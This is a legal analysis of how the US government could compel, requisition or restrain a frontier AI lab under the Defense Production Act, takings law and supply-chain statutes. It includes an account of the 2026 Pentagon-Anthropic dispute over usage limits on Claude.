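Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* once gave the President a power that would have suited an AI lab better than plant seizure. The President could requisition equipment, supplies, parts, and the materials or facilities needed to make or run them. The government could take these items without occupying the plant that made them. It could also take only "the use thereof," which sounds like copying a model and leaving the original.

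The President had to find that the national defense needed the property, that the need was too urgent to wait or to look for another source, and that officials had exhausted every other way of getting it on fair terms. The example lab's refusal would be strong evidence for the third finding. The government then set a price. An owner who disputed the price received 75 percent of it at once and had three years to sue for more.

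The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* extended the act's powers over orders and allocations but let Title II, which authorized requisitions, end on June 30 of that year. The government can still use the act to direct a company's work, but not to requisition its property. A court would recognize the difference if officials tried to use an ordinary purchase order to take that property.

### Montgomery Ward, a takeover against the owner's will

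Most companies the US government took over during World War II cooperated or at least complied, but Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with some 30 million customers, did not. The government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the war, and *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) calls this case the most controversial.

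The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and refused to obey the National War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes. The company's Chicago workers struck on April 12, 1944. On April 25, President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize its Chicago plants, citing his authority under the Constitution and federal law and as commander in chief. When Avery refused to leave his office two days later, two soldiers carried him out of the building in front of a news photographer.

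The seizure achieved little. Avery could still run most of the company by telephone, and about 60 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll thought the seizure was a mistake. The government gave the company back on May 9, after the workers held a union election and returned to their jobs. A judge was still deciding whether the seizure was legal, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018).

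Avery kept defying the board, and in December 1944 Roosevelt sent in the Army, which took over the company's operations in nine cities. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt condemned "strikes by employers against their Government." On the day the Army moved in, government lawyers asked a judge to declare the seizure lawful and order Avery's executives not to interfere.

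The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the President seize a plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war, if a strike had interrupted its work. Montgomery Ward mostly sold things that others had made, so the case depended on whether "production" included distribution. In January 1945 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), ruled against the government. Judge Philip Sullivan had looked up "production" in several dictionaries and found no definition that included distribution. He also held that the President had no power of his own to seize the stores, which were far from any battlefield.

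Sullivan put his ruling on hold during the appeal, so the Army stayed. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit noted that the company's own factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold. A majority of the judges still found for the government, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The Army returned the properties on October 18, 1945, after almost ten months, just before the government's response was due in the Supreme Court. On November 5 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment because there was no longer anything to decide, which left no binding ruling on whether the Army had been entitled to hold the properties.

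An AI lab would have trouble repeating Avery's argument, because it produces its models. The dispute would instead be over whether a model counts as an article or a material. A lab might still argue that running a finished model for customers is closer to distribution than to production.

The lab's past statements could also hurt it. Montgomery Ward had filed 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods, saying the goods were needed for the war effort. When the company later denied being essential, Attorney General Francis Biddle cited those applications against it. If a lab has told the Pentagon that its models are vital to national security, government lawyers would probably quote those statements in the same way.

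Remote access is the modern equivalent of Avery's telephone. Occupying the building with soldiers would do little good if the managers could still log in and delete or move the weights, so officials would need the cloud provider to change the credentials within the first few minutes.

Unlike section 18, the 1943 law let the President seize a plant without first placing an order and receiving a refusal, as Sullivan pointed out. That law has expired, so outside wartime, a President who wanted to repeat the Montgomery Ward seizure would have to start with an order.

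### Eminent domain and trade secrets

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, but it does not authorize the President to take property. Congress has to do that. When the Army condemned a laundry in Omaha in 1942, it acted under the Second War Powers Act of that year, as Judge Sanborn noted on appeal. Federal law has a standing procedure for condemning land and buildings that an agency has authority to acquire. With that authority and enough money, an agency could condemn a data center, but the procedure does not cover software.

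Legal authority also determines whether a judge will block the taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that courts should not enjoin a taking that the law authorizes if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The steel companies got their injunction because Truman had no such authority. A lab that wanted to keep its weights would therefore mostly argue that the statute does not cover them. If it conceded that point and disputed only the compensation, it would probably receive just money, years later.

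*Monsanto* is also why weights count as property. In that case, the Court said that trade secrets are private property under the Fifth Amendment. Companies seeking to register pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and for some years the law guaranteed that certain data would stay secret. The Court held that the agency would have to pay if it used those data to approve competitors' products.

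AI labs rely on that holding more than most companies do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. Patents protect inventions that a company can define precisely, while much of a lab's progress comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret.

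Courts have said little about how far this protection goes. Musser found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute because it took trade secrets, a Massachusetts law on tobacco formulas. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons: one thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is automatically a taking, while the other thought judges should weigh the loss against the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

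Neither approach quite fits a government that copies the weights and keeps them secret, since the lab still has its model and its rivals still do not. The lab would argue that it has lost the right to decide who has a copy. This is a good argument, because the Supreme Court has found a taking where a New York State law made a building's owner give up a bit of roof for a cable box, although the box, unlike a copy of the weights, took up some of the owner's space. The lab's argument would be weaker if it had handed over the weights voluntarily, such as for a safety test, without a promise about what the government would do with them.

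An order to stop work could be much cheaper for the government than a takeover. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, to free equipment and miners for war work, but the government never occupied the mines. The owners argued that the order had taken their right to mine gold, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). A lab ordered to pause training might therefore recover nothing, even if the pause ruined it, while a lab whose computers the government occupied for a week would be entitled to rent. Congress drew a similar line in section 706, which provides compensation for the use or control of a station but does not mention any for closing one.

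### What it would cost

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The US defense budget for fiscal year 2026 was roughly $1 trillion, so buying the whole company at that price would have cost about 21 months of defense spending.

The government might not owe the exact market price, because courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes. They would probably start from the price before news of the taking became public. The government would also take on the company's huge computing commitments.

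The government would still have to pay if it took only half the company. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI companies as a one-time tax. Half of Anthropic was worth $875 billion at its first closing price. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, argues that calling the plan a tax would not remove the duty to pay, because the government would be taking ownership and control.

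Temporary control costs less than a permanent taking, and a wartime case shows how courts work out the amount. The Army took over an Omaha laundry and used it for soldiers' washing until 1946, so the company could not serve its regular customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed more than rent for the building and machines. The company could also recover for the customer routes it had built up, if it could prove their value with evidence such as past earnings. But that award could not exceed the value of controlling the routes temporarily, so an owner whose customers never came back might not recover the full loss.

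The other case concerned a coal mine that the government held from May 1 to October 12, 1943, to prevent a strike. The mine kept working throughout, but the Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96. A lower court awarded it only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that came from the government's operation, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951. A later suit, *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, concerned seizures lasting until 1947, during which the company's president ran the mine for the government.

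Under these two cases, the government could owe an AI lab very different amounts. Suppose it took over all of Anthropic's capacity for six months, as the Army took over the laundry. If investors expect a return of 8 percent a year on $1.75 trillion, half a year of control is worth about $70 billion. That is only an illustration, and a court might instead use the company's profits, which could give a much lower number. If the government instead left the managers in place, let them keep serving customers and gave only a few instructions, it might owe no more than the losses those instructions caused.

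The government could owe the lab almost any amount for copying its weights. Courts normally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the taker's gain. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that some clients whose interest had gone to a legal aid program were owed nothing, because they could not have earned any net interest on the money themselves. The government would likewise argue that the lab has lost nothing, because it still has its model and all of its customers.

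The lab would argue that its investors paid for exclusivity. If a court found that the government's copy reduced the value of a company like Anthropic by 1 percent, the government would owe $17.5 billion. It would owe $350 billion if the court expected the copy to reach rivals and put the loss at 20 percent.

Such figures are hard to choose between. Nobody sells complete copies of frontier weights on an open market, so there are no comparable sales. The Court observed in the laundry case that a property's value to its owner may "differ widely from its value to the taker," and relied on market demand to find a price. The example lab's best model has no past earnings either, because it is unreleased. The lab's loss also depends on what officials do with the copy after the price is set, and the copy may soon be out of date.

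Congress could make this easier by creating a compensation procedure in advance. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first, and the Court accepted that. Musser recommends something similar for AI regulation, partly because a court is less likely to strike down a statute that provides a way to claim compensation.

### If Congress has not set money aside

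The older statutes have different payment rules. Under section 706, the President decides what the government owes and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who is dissatisfied with that amount gets 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. Under the 1917 law, the owner gets only 50 percent immediately, and the President can place orders only within the amounts Congress has appropriated.

If Congress has not provided for compensation, the lab can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States. The Treasury pays judgments from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit, so a President could seize a lab and leave taxpayers with an enormous bill without Congress ever voting on the payment. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that bars such payments from the fund, though the President could veto it.

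In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to read the Communications Act as letting regulators force telephone companies to give competitors space in their buildings. The court reasoned in part that such orders would be takings and would expose the Treasury to claims Congress had not authorized. A lab could make the same argument about section 18 or any other vaguely worded statute. If the government's reading would commit the country to paying $1 trillion, a judge would want clear evidence that Congress intended that.

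### Acquiring a stake by agreement

The government can avoid most of these questions if the company consents. In August 2025, for example, the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The Volokh Conspiracy says President Trump used tools such as subsidies and regulatory pressure to acquire stakes in companies including Intel. It considers this approach open to legal challenge too, but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. It also reports that by June 2026 the administration was considering stakes in the major AI companies. That month, Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, warning other executives that momentum was with those who want to nationalize the labs.

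A frontier lab would be harder to persuade than Intel was. Ten percent of Anthropic was worth about $175 billion at the first close, almost 20 times what the government paid for its share of Intel. Officials have no unpaid grants of that size to convert into stock, so they would have to rely on things the lab wants from the government, such as contracts and permission to export.

A passive stake on Intel's terms would also give the government a share of the profits, but it would not meet any of the four demands. To get the weights or a promise to pause training, officials would have to write that requirement into the agreement. The example lab has already refused, so they would need to offer it much more or make a credible threat.

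## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law the government would most likely use to threaten a frontier AI lab. It lets the President require a company to put government orders ahead of its other work, and control the use of scarce resources, without declaring an emergency or seizing the company. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator calls it one of the government's "most powerful and adaptable industrial policy tools" in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The government can almost certainly use the act to get priority access to a service that an AI lab already sells. Lawyers disagree about whether it can also use the act to demand a model that the lab keeps to itself, or a model's weights.

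### In force until December 11, 2026

Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has also let it lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, moved the expiry date of the Defense Production Act's temporary provisions from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House cleared the law on September 1 by 370 votes to 48, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports, and the President signed it the next day. The temporary provisions were therefore still in force on December 5, 2026, with six days left. In late November, Congress still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another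 stopgap by the same deadline, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A separate bill, outlined in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would renew the Defense Production Act for five years and revise parts of it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that would survive a lapse because they never expire. They forbid wage and price controls without Congress's approval, protect companies from lawsuits for obeying orders, allow voluntary agreements among competitors, and let the President block foreign investments. Contracts already made under the act would also stay in force. For military orders, officials could use section 18 of the Selective Service Act and its counterpart in Title 10. President George H. W. Bush did this in January 1991, during the Gulf crisis, when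 the Defense Production Act had lapsed.

### Rated orders and allocations

Section 101 gives the President the act's two main powers. The first covers rated orders, which are contracts or purchase orders that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The President can give priority to any contract he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and can require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing it to accept it. The second is allocation, which lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, including who may use them and for what, on whatever terms he considers necessary for the national defense.

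A 2012 executive order delegated these powers to cabinet departments by type of resource. The Energy Department handles fuel, for example, and the Agriculture Department handles food. The Commerce Department handles most other resources, which would include AI models and computing power.

Congress has defined "national defense" broadly to cover military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, the protection of critical infrastructure, and preparation for disasters, including man-made ones. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, points out that Presidents can use the act outside wartime and for more than military needs. It was discussing an Energy Department order to Sable, an oil company. Sable then asked a federal court to declare that the order freed it from state law. President Trump invoked the act again in October 2026 to raise oil production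 (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). A lab that sells to the military would easily fit the definition. A lab whose model could break into power grids probably would too, even if the Pentagon didn't want to buy anything from it.

The Act also defines the resources it covers broadly. "Materials" include products, items of supply, and technical information "ancillary to" their use. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item. "Facilities" are buildings and the services that go with them. Running a model for a customer is plainly a service and a cloud provider's data center is a facility, but model weights are harder to classify.

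Before officials control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, section 101(b) requires the President to make two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting that market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The protection for companies is narrow because these findings are required only for the general distribution of materials. Rationing advanced chips across the country would require both findings, but an order about one lab's computing service probably would not.

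### How Presidents have used these powers

Most use of the act is routine. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly with contractors that want the business. Rozenshtein notes that these orders have included software and information technology.

Allocation is much rarer, and officials have barely used it since the Korean War, when the government rationed steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian users. In November 1951 the National Production Authority, which ran the allocations, also stopped a new technology. It banned the manufacture of color television sets for the public, to save scarce materials. CBS, which had the most at stake, had already agreed to stop production and did not fight the ban, which ended in 1953.

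One of the best-known recent uses of the act came during the pandemic. On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to use it to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. General Motors had never sold a ventilator, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. On April 8 the health department announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August. General Motors complied, so no court decided whether a carmaker could have refused.

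A month later, coronavirus outbreaks were closing slaughterhouses. Trump signed an executive order that made the section 101(b) findings for meat and poultry and delegated powers over the supply to the agriculture secretary. The order let the secretary require plants to stay open, but did not itself require it, as many people thought. When families of workers who had died sued the meat company Tyson, the company argued that it had acted under federal direction and that the cases belonged in federal court. An appeals court disagreed in 2021. An AI lab that gave officials what they informally asked for could face the same problem if a customer or shareholder later sued it.

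### A rated order from issue to enforcement

Suppose the Pentagon wants the example lab to use its best model to defend military networks. A contracting officer sends the lab an order with the four elements Commerce Department rules require: a rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense use. The rating is normally "DO," which puts the order ahead of all unrated work. The few most urgent programs get "DX," which puts their orders ahead of DO orders as well.

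The lab has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though an order for emergency preparedness can cut this to hours. The lab may not reject an order because its schedule is full of work for other customers. It may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, or give it different terms. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the cloud provider would have to put the lab's government work first.

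Under the rules, a company must reject an order that it cannot fill by the date given, and offer the earliest date that it can meet. It may reject an order in several other cases, and three of them could help an AI lab:

- The buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale.
- The order is for an item that the company does not supply, or a service that it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

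The third exception closely fits the example lab, whose best model works on the lab's own research and has no customers. But all three exceptions apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise. The lab would reject the order, and Commerce would probably direct it to accept. The lab could then ask for an exemption, but it would have to comply while waiting for an answer.

Willfully refusing to comply with an order under the Act is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A general sentencing law raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, or to twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. The prison term probably matters more to managers than the fine, but a criminal trial is too slow to be of much use in an emergency.

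Officials who needed to act quickly would ask a court for an injunction. Section 706 says a court "shall" grant one once the government shows that a company has broken the act or is about to. The judge could probably still refuse, because the Supreme Court held in 1944 that almost identical words in a wartime price-control law left judges their usual discretion. If the judge issued the injunction and the lab still refused to comply, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose substantial daily fines.

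Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks a lab would be more likely to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Complying would protect its managers from criminal prosecution. This is a reasonable plan if the government demands access to a model, because a judge can end that access later, but a poor one if it demands the weights.

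Under section 707 of the act, nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it put military production for Vietnam first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but an appeals court threw out the award in 1976 and held that informal government priorities, like formal ones, could excuse the delay.

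This protection makes it easier for officials to work through a lab's suppliers. A cloud provider that moved the lab's computers to government work would have a good defense if the lab sued it for breach of contract, so it would have little reason to resist. But the protection does not include reimbursement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders could not recover from the government what they paid to settle veterans' lawsuits.

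### Models that the lab does not sell

If the order is for a model the lab already sells, the lab has almost no grounds to refuse. It would have to serve the government first, and its other customers would get whatever capacity was left. Officials could then use a model that any customer can buy, but not the unreleased model that gives the lab its lead.

An order for the unreleased model raises the main dispute about the act, which is whether the government can compel a company to supply something it does not normally supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broad view that it can. Section 101 refers to anyone "capable" of doing the work, not to anyone who already sells it, and a lab that runs a model all day for its own researchers can certainly run it for the Pentagon. The 2020 order for General Motors, a carmaker, to make ventilators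 also supports this view.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, takes the narrow view. He thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies accept orders for products outside their usual business. But he does not oppose using the act on AI. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report he wrote for Georgetown University's CSET, argues that the act would be more effective if Congress updated it and officials used it fully, but suggests saving the most extraordinary powers, such as allocation, for an emergency.

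The wording of section 101 also gives the narrow view some support. The President can compel companies to accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which suggests a company that already has other customers the government can be served ahead of. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, the rule that an executive power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. Rozenshtein expects this doctrine to matter more the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products. But he notes that the act clearly authorizes some compulsion of private companies, unlike many statutes to which courts have applied the doctrine.

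The broad view is probably stronger for the example lab, because the lab already sells access to weaker models and a judge could easily regard its best model as a newer version of the same service. A company that had never sold access to any model would have a better case.

### Usage limits and retraining

Officials might also want the lab to drop its usage limits, such as a ban on using its models in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic concerned such limits, though officials had apparently abandoned the threat by the end of the same week, according to Lawfare.

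The government's argument is that only the contract changes, while the weights and capabilities stay the same. A lab can normally insist on its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can override that. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the national defense requires. The lab would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a model without them. It could add that the rule against discrimination entitles the government only to the same terms as comparable customers. This point would fail if the lab had ever waived its limits for a favored customer.

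Bullock thinks neither side has "a slam dunk," and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. Both judgments seem right, at least for limits that exist only on paper.

Some limits are built into the model, which the lab has trained to refuse certain requests. Removing them requires retraining, and the retrained model looks much more like a new product. Officials could argue that the act still applies because its definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the situation to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not granted the power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which mainly fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would be in a stronger position under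 the Defense Production Act. A lab could also raise a First Amendment objection, arguing that its choices in training a model are a form of expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

An order to retrain a model is also difficult to enforce. A judge can tell whether a lab has opened an account for the Pentagon, but would find it much harder to tell whether engineers who dislike an order have done their best, especially if the retrained model performs badly for reasons nobody fully understands.

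### The weights

To obtain the weights through a rated order, the government would first have to show that they are "materials" or something else that an order can cover. It has a decent argument, because products and items of supply do not have to be physical objects, and agencies already buy software through rated orders. Commerce's rules also define an "item" to include technical information and processes, which might extend to the lab's training methods. The lab would respond that under the statute, technical information counts as a material only if it is ancillary to the use of something else, and that the weights are not ancillary because they are what makes the product work.

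The lab's better argument is that it sells the use of its models and has never sold a copy of one, so an order for a copy is for something it does not supply, even if anyone can buy access to the model. A court may also be unwilling to let officials use a purchase order to revive the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953. Setting the price would be another problem, because the rule against overcharging the government depends on comparable sales.

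Officials could avoid some of the problems with demanding a model's weights by ordering a service that requires a copy of them. If the lab already runs its models on classified government networks, the Pentagon could order it to install its best model there too. The weights would then be on machines the government controls, although the lab would still own the weights and the contract would limit how officials could use them. Such an order is easier to defend than a demand for the weights themselves and would meet an urgent military need almost as well, but it would not entitle the government to study the weights or train a successor from them.

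### Employees can resign

Section 101 excludes "contracts of employment", so the President cannot use a rated order to keep a researcher in a job. An order binds the lab as a company. Its managers would have to assign staff to the work, but those staff could resign. The managers could then probably defend themselves by showing that they had tried to fill the order and no longer had the staff.

Officials would have a weak argument for using the allocation power instead. The employment exception appears only in the part of section 101 about orders, and "services" include "any effort" needed for a defense program. But this reading would turn a law about production into a labor draft, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The exception does not cover the lab's contracts with outside firms, so the government could give a priority rating to a contract for preparing training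 data or maintaining servers.

The exception also matters less as AI does more of the research. Unlike an ordinary software company, which relies mostly on employees who can leave, the example lab gets most of its valuable work from a model, and running a model is a service that the government can order. If half of the engineers resigned in protest, the Pentagon might still get most of what it wanted.

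### Redirecting chips to stop a training run

No part of the act expressly lets the President order a company to stop developing a technology, but the allocation power might allow something close to that. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, to stop using certain materials or facilities, or to divert them from one purpose to another. A directive could therefore bar the example lab's cloud provider from supplying computing power for training runs above a certain size.

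The broad reading of "allocate" would support an order to leave the chips idle, because deciding who gets a resource includes deciding that someone gets none. Makers of color television sets were denied materials this way in 1951. On the narrow reading, an allocation must share out something scarce so that the national defense gets enough of it. In 1951 the materials were scarce and the military needed them, but if the government had no use for the chips and simply wanted them idle, the shortage would be a pretext.

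The lab could also invoke Commerce's own rules. They allow allocation only when rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or would seriously disrupt the economy for a long time. They also require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not to make any one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order aimed at a single lab, or at the provider that serves it, would fit these rules poorly. Commerce could change them, and Congress has exempted regulations under the act from much of the usual rulemaking procedure, but changing them to reach one company would risk a lawsuit.

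Officials might find it simpler to use the chips themselves. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the government could build a public cloud for AI by obtaining advanced chips under section 101, or by buying them under Title III of the act, which funds industrial capacity for defense. But a high-priority order for most of a data center's capacity would also displace whoever had reserved it. If the Pentagon had real work for the machines, a displaced lab would have trouble calling the order a pretext.

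The cost would be manageable. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $144 million a month, far less than the price of buying a frontier lab. Covering all the computing capacity available to the lab would be harder. A large lab rents from several providers, so officials would need orders for all of them and would have to keep finding defense work for every cluster the lab might move to. The lab could also keep using any remaining capacity for smaller experiments while its model planned the next large run.

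The act would help even less with secrecy. Officials could perhaps make an allocation on the condition that the lab not supply its best model to anyone else. That would restrict a service, but it might not stop the lab's researchers from publishing a paper about how the model works.

### Reports, inspections and voluntary agreements

Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials could use it to find out how far ahead a lab is. It is the only part of the act that a President has formally used to regulate frontier AI development. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training runs, their ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own thresholds,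 the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as well as very large computing clusters. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

Critics thought this stretched the act. The information has to help administer or enforce the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials could argue that AI labs are part of that industry, but safety test results are only loosely related to how much a company can produce. The National Taxpayers Union, which favors limited government, objects in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* to what it regards as a novel expansion of the President's authority. It quotes Phil Gramm, a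 former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law." No court ruled on the reporting requirement before it ended. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, though it does not make every demand lawful.

The government's power to demand information under section 705 may be more useful than it sounds if a lab has a takeoff lead. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's internal data, but the government could demand the full record, including unreleased models' results and the share of research that AI was doing. Officials would normally have to keep confidential business information secret. The power also lasts two years longer than the act's temporary provisions, so if those expired on December 11, 2026, officials could still demand reports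 until December 2028.

Section 721, which covers the review of foreign investment, is less useful here. The President can block a foreign purchase or force a foreign investor to sell, which might matter to some of the example lab's shareholders but would not give the government control over the lab's research. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists section 721 among the somewhat less promising powers.

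Section 708 could help officials who want the whole industry to slow down. Labs that agreed to pause training might be breaking antitrust law. If the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, and companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Lab managers who would pause only if their rivals did too might welcome a similar agreement for AI. The example lab could still decline to sign, and its rivals would then have to decide whether to pause while the leader kept training.

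## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to using the Defense Production Act against a frontier lab in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it. He wanted the company to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, but Hegseth issued no order under the act. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won most of its claims in California in August and lost in Washington in September. Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a lab to work for it.

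### The limits Anthropic kept

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than commercial customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

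Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025, Pentagon negotiators asked Anthropic to remove all its limits so that the military and its contractors could use Claude for any lawful purpose. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials to put the same condition into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

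The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons. He also argued that Congress had written the existing surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible, so a lawful use could still collect more about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. Officials said they could not let a private company dictate how they used their tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reported. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, gave two examples. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, and that an Anthropic executive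 had later questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the executive's questions as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he did not object to how it had used Claude.

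A commander who had to telephone a company in the middle of a crisis would have a real problem. But the military had worked under these limits for two years, and its officials had only praised Claude before the negotiations. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

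### From ultimatum to ban in a week

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 but said Anthropic was not walking away from negotiations (O'Brien, 2026).

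At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

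Michael's four-page justification was dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the official notice, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

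### The two supply-chain statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

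| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a technology product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required |
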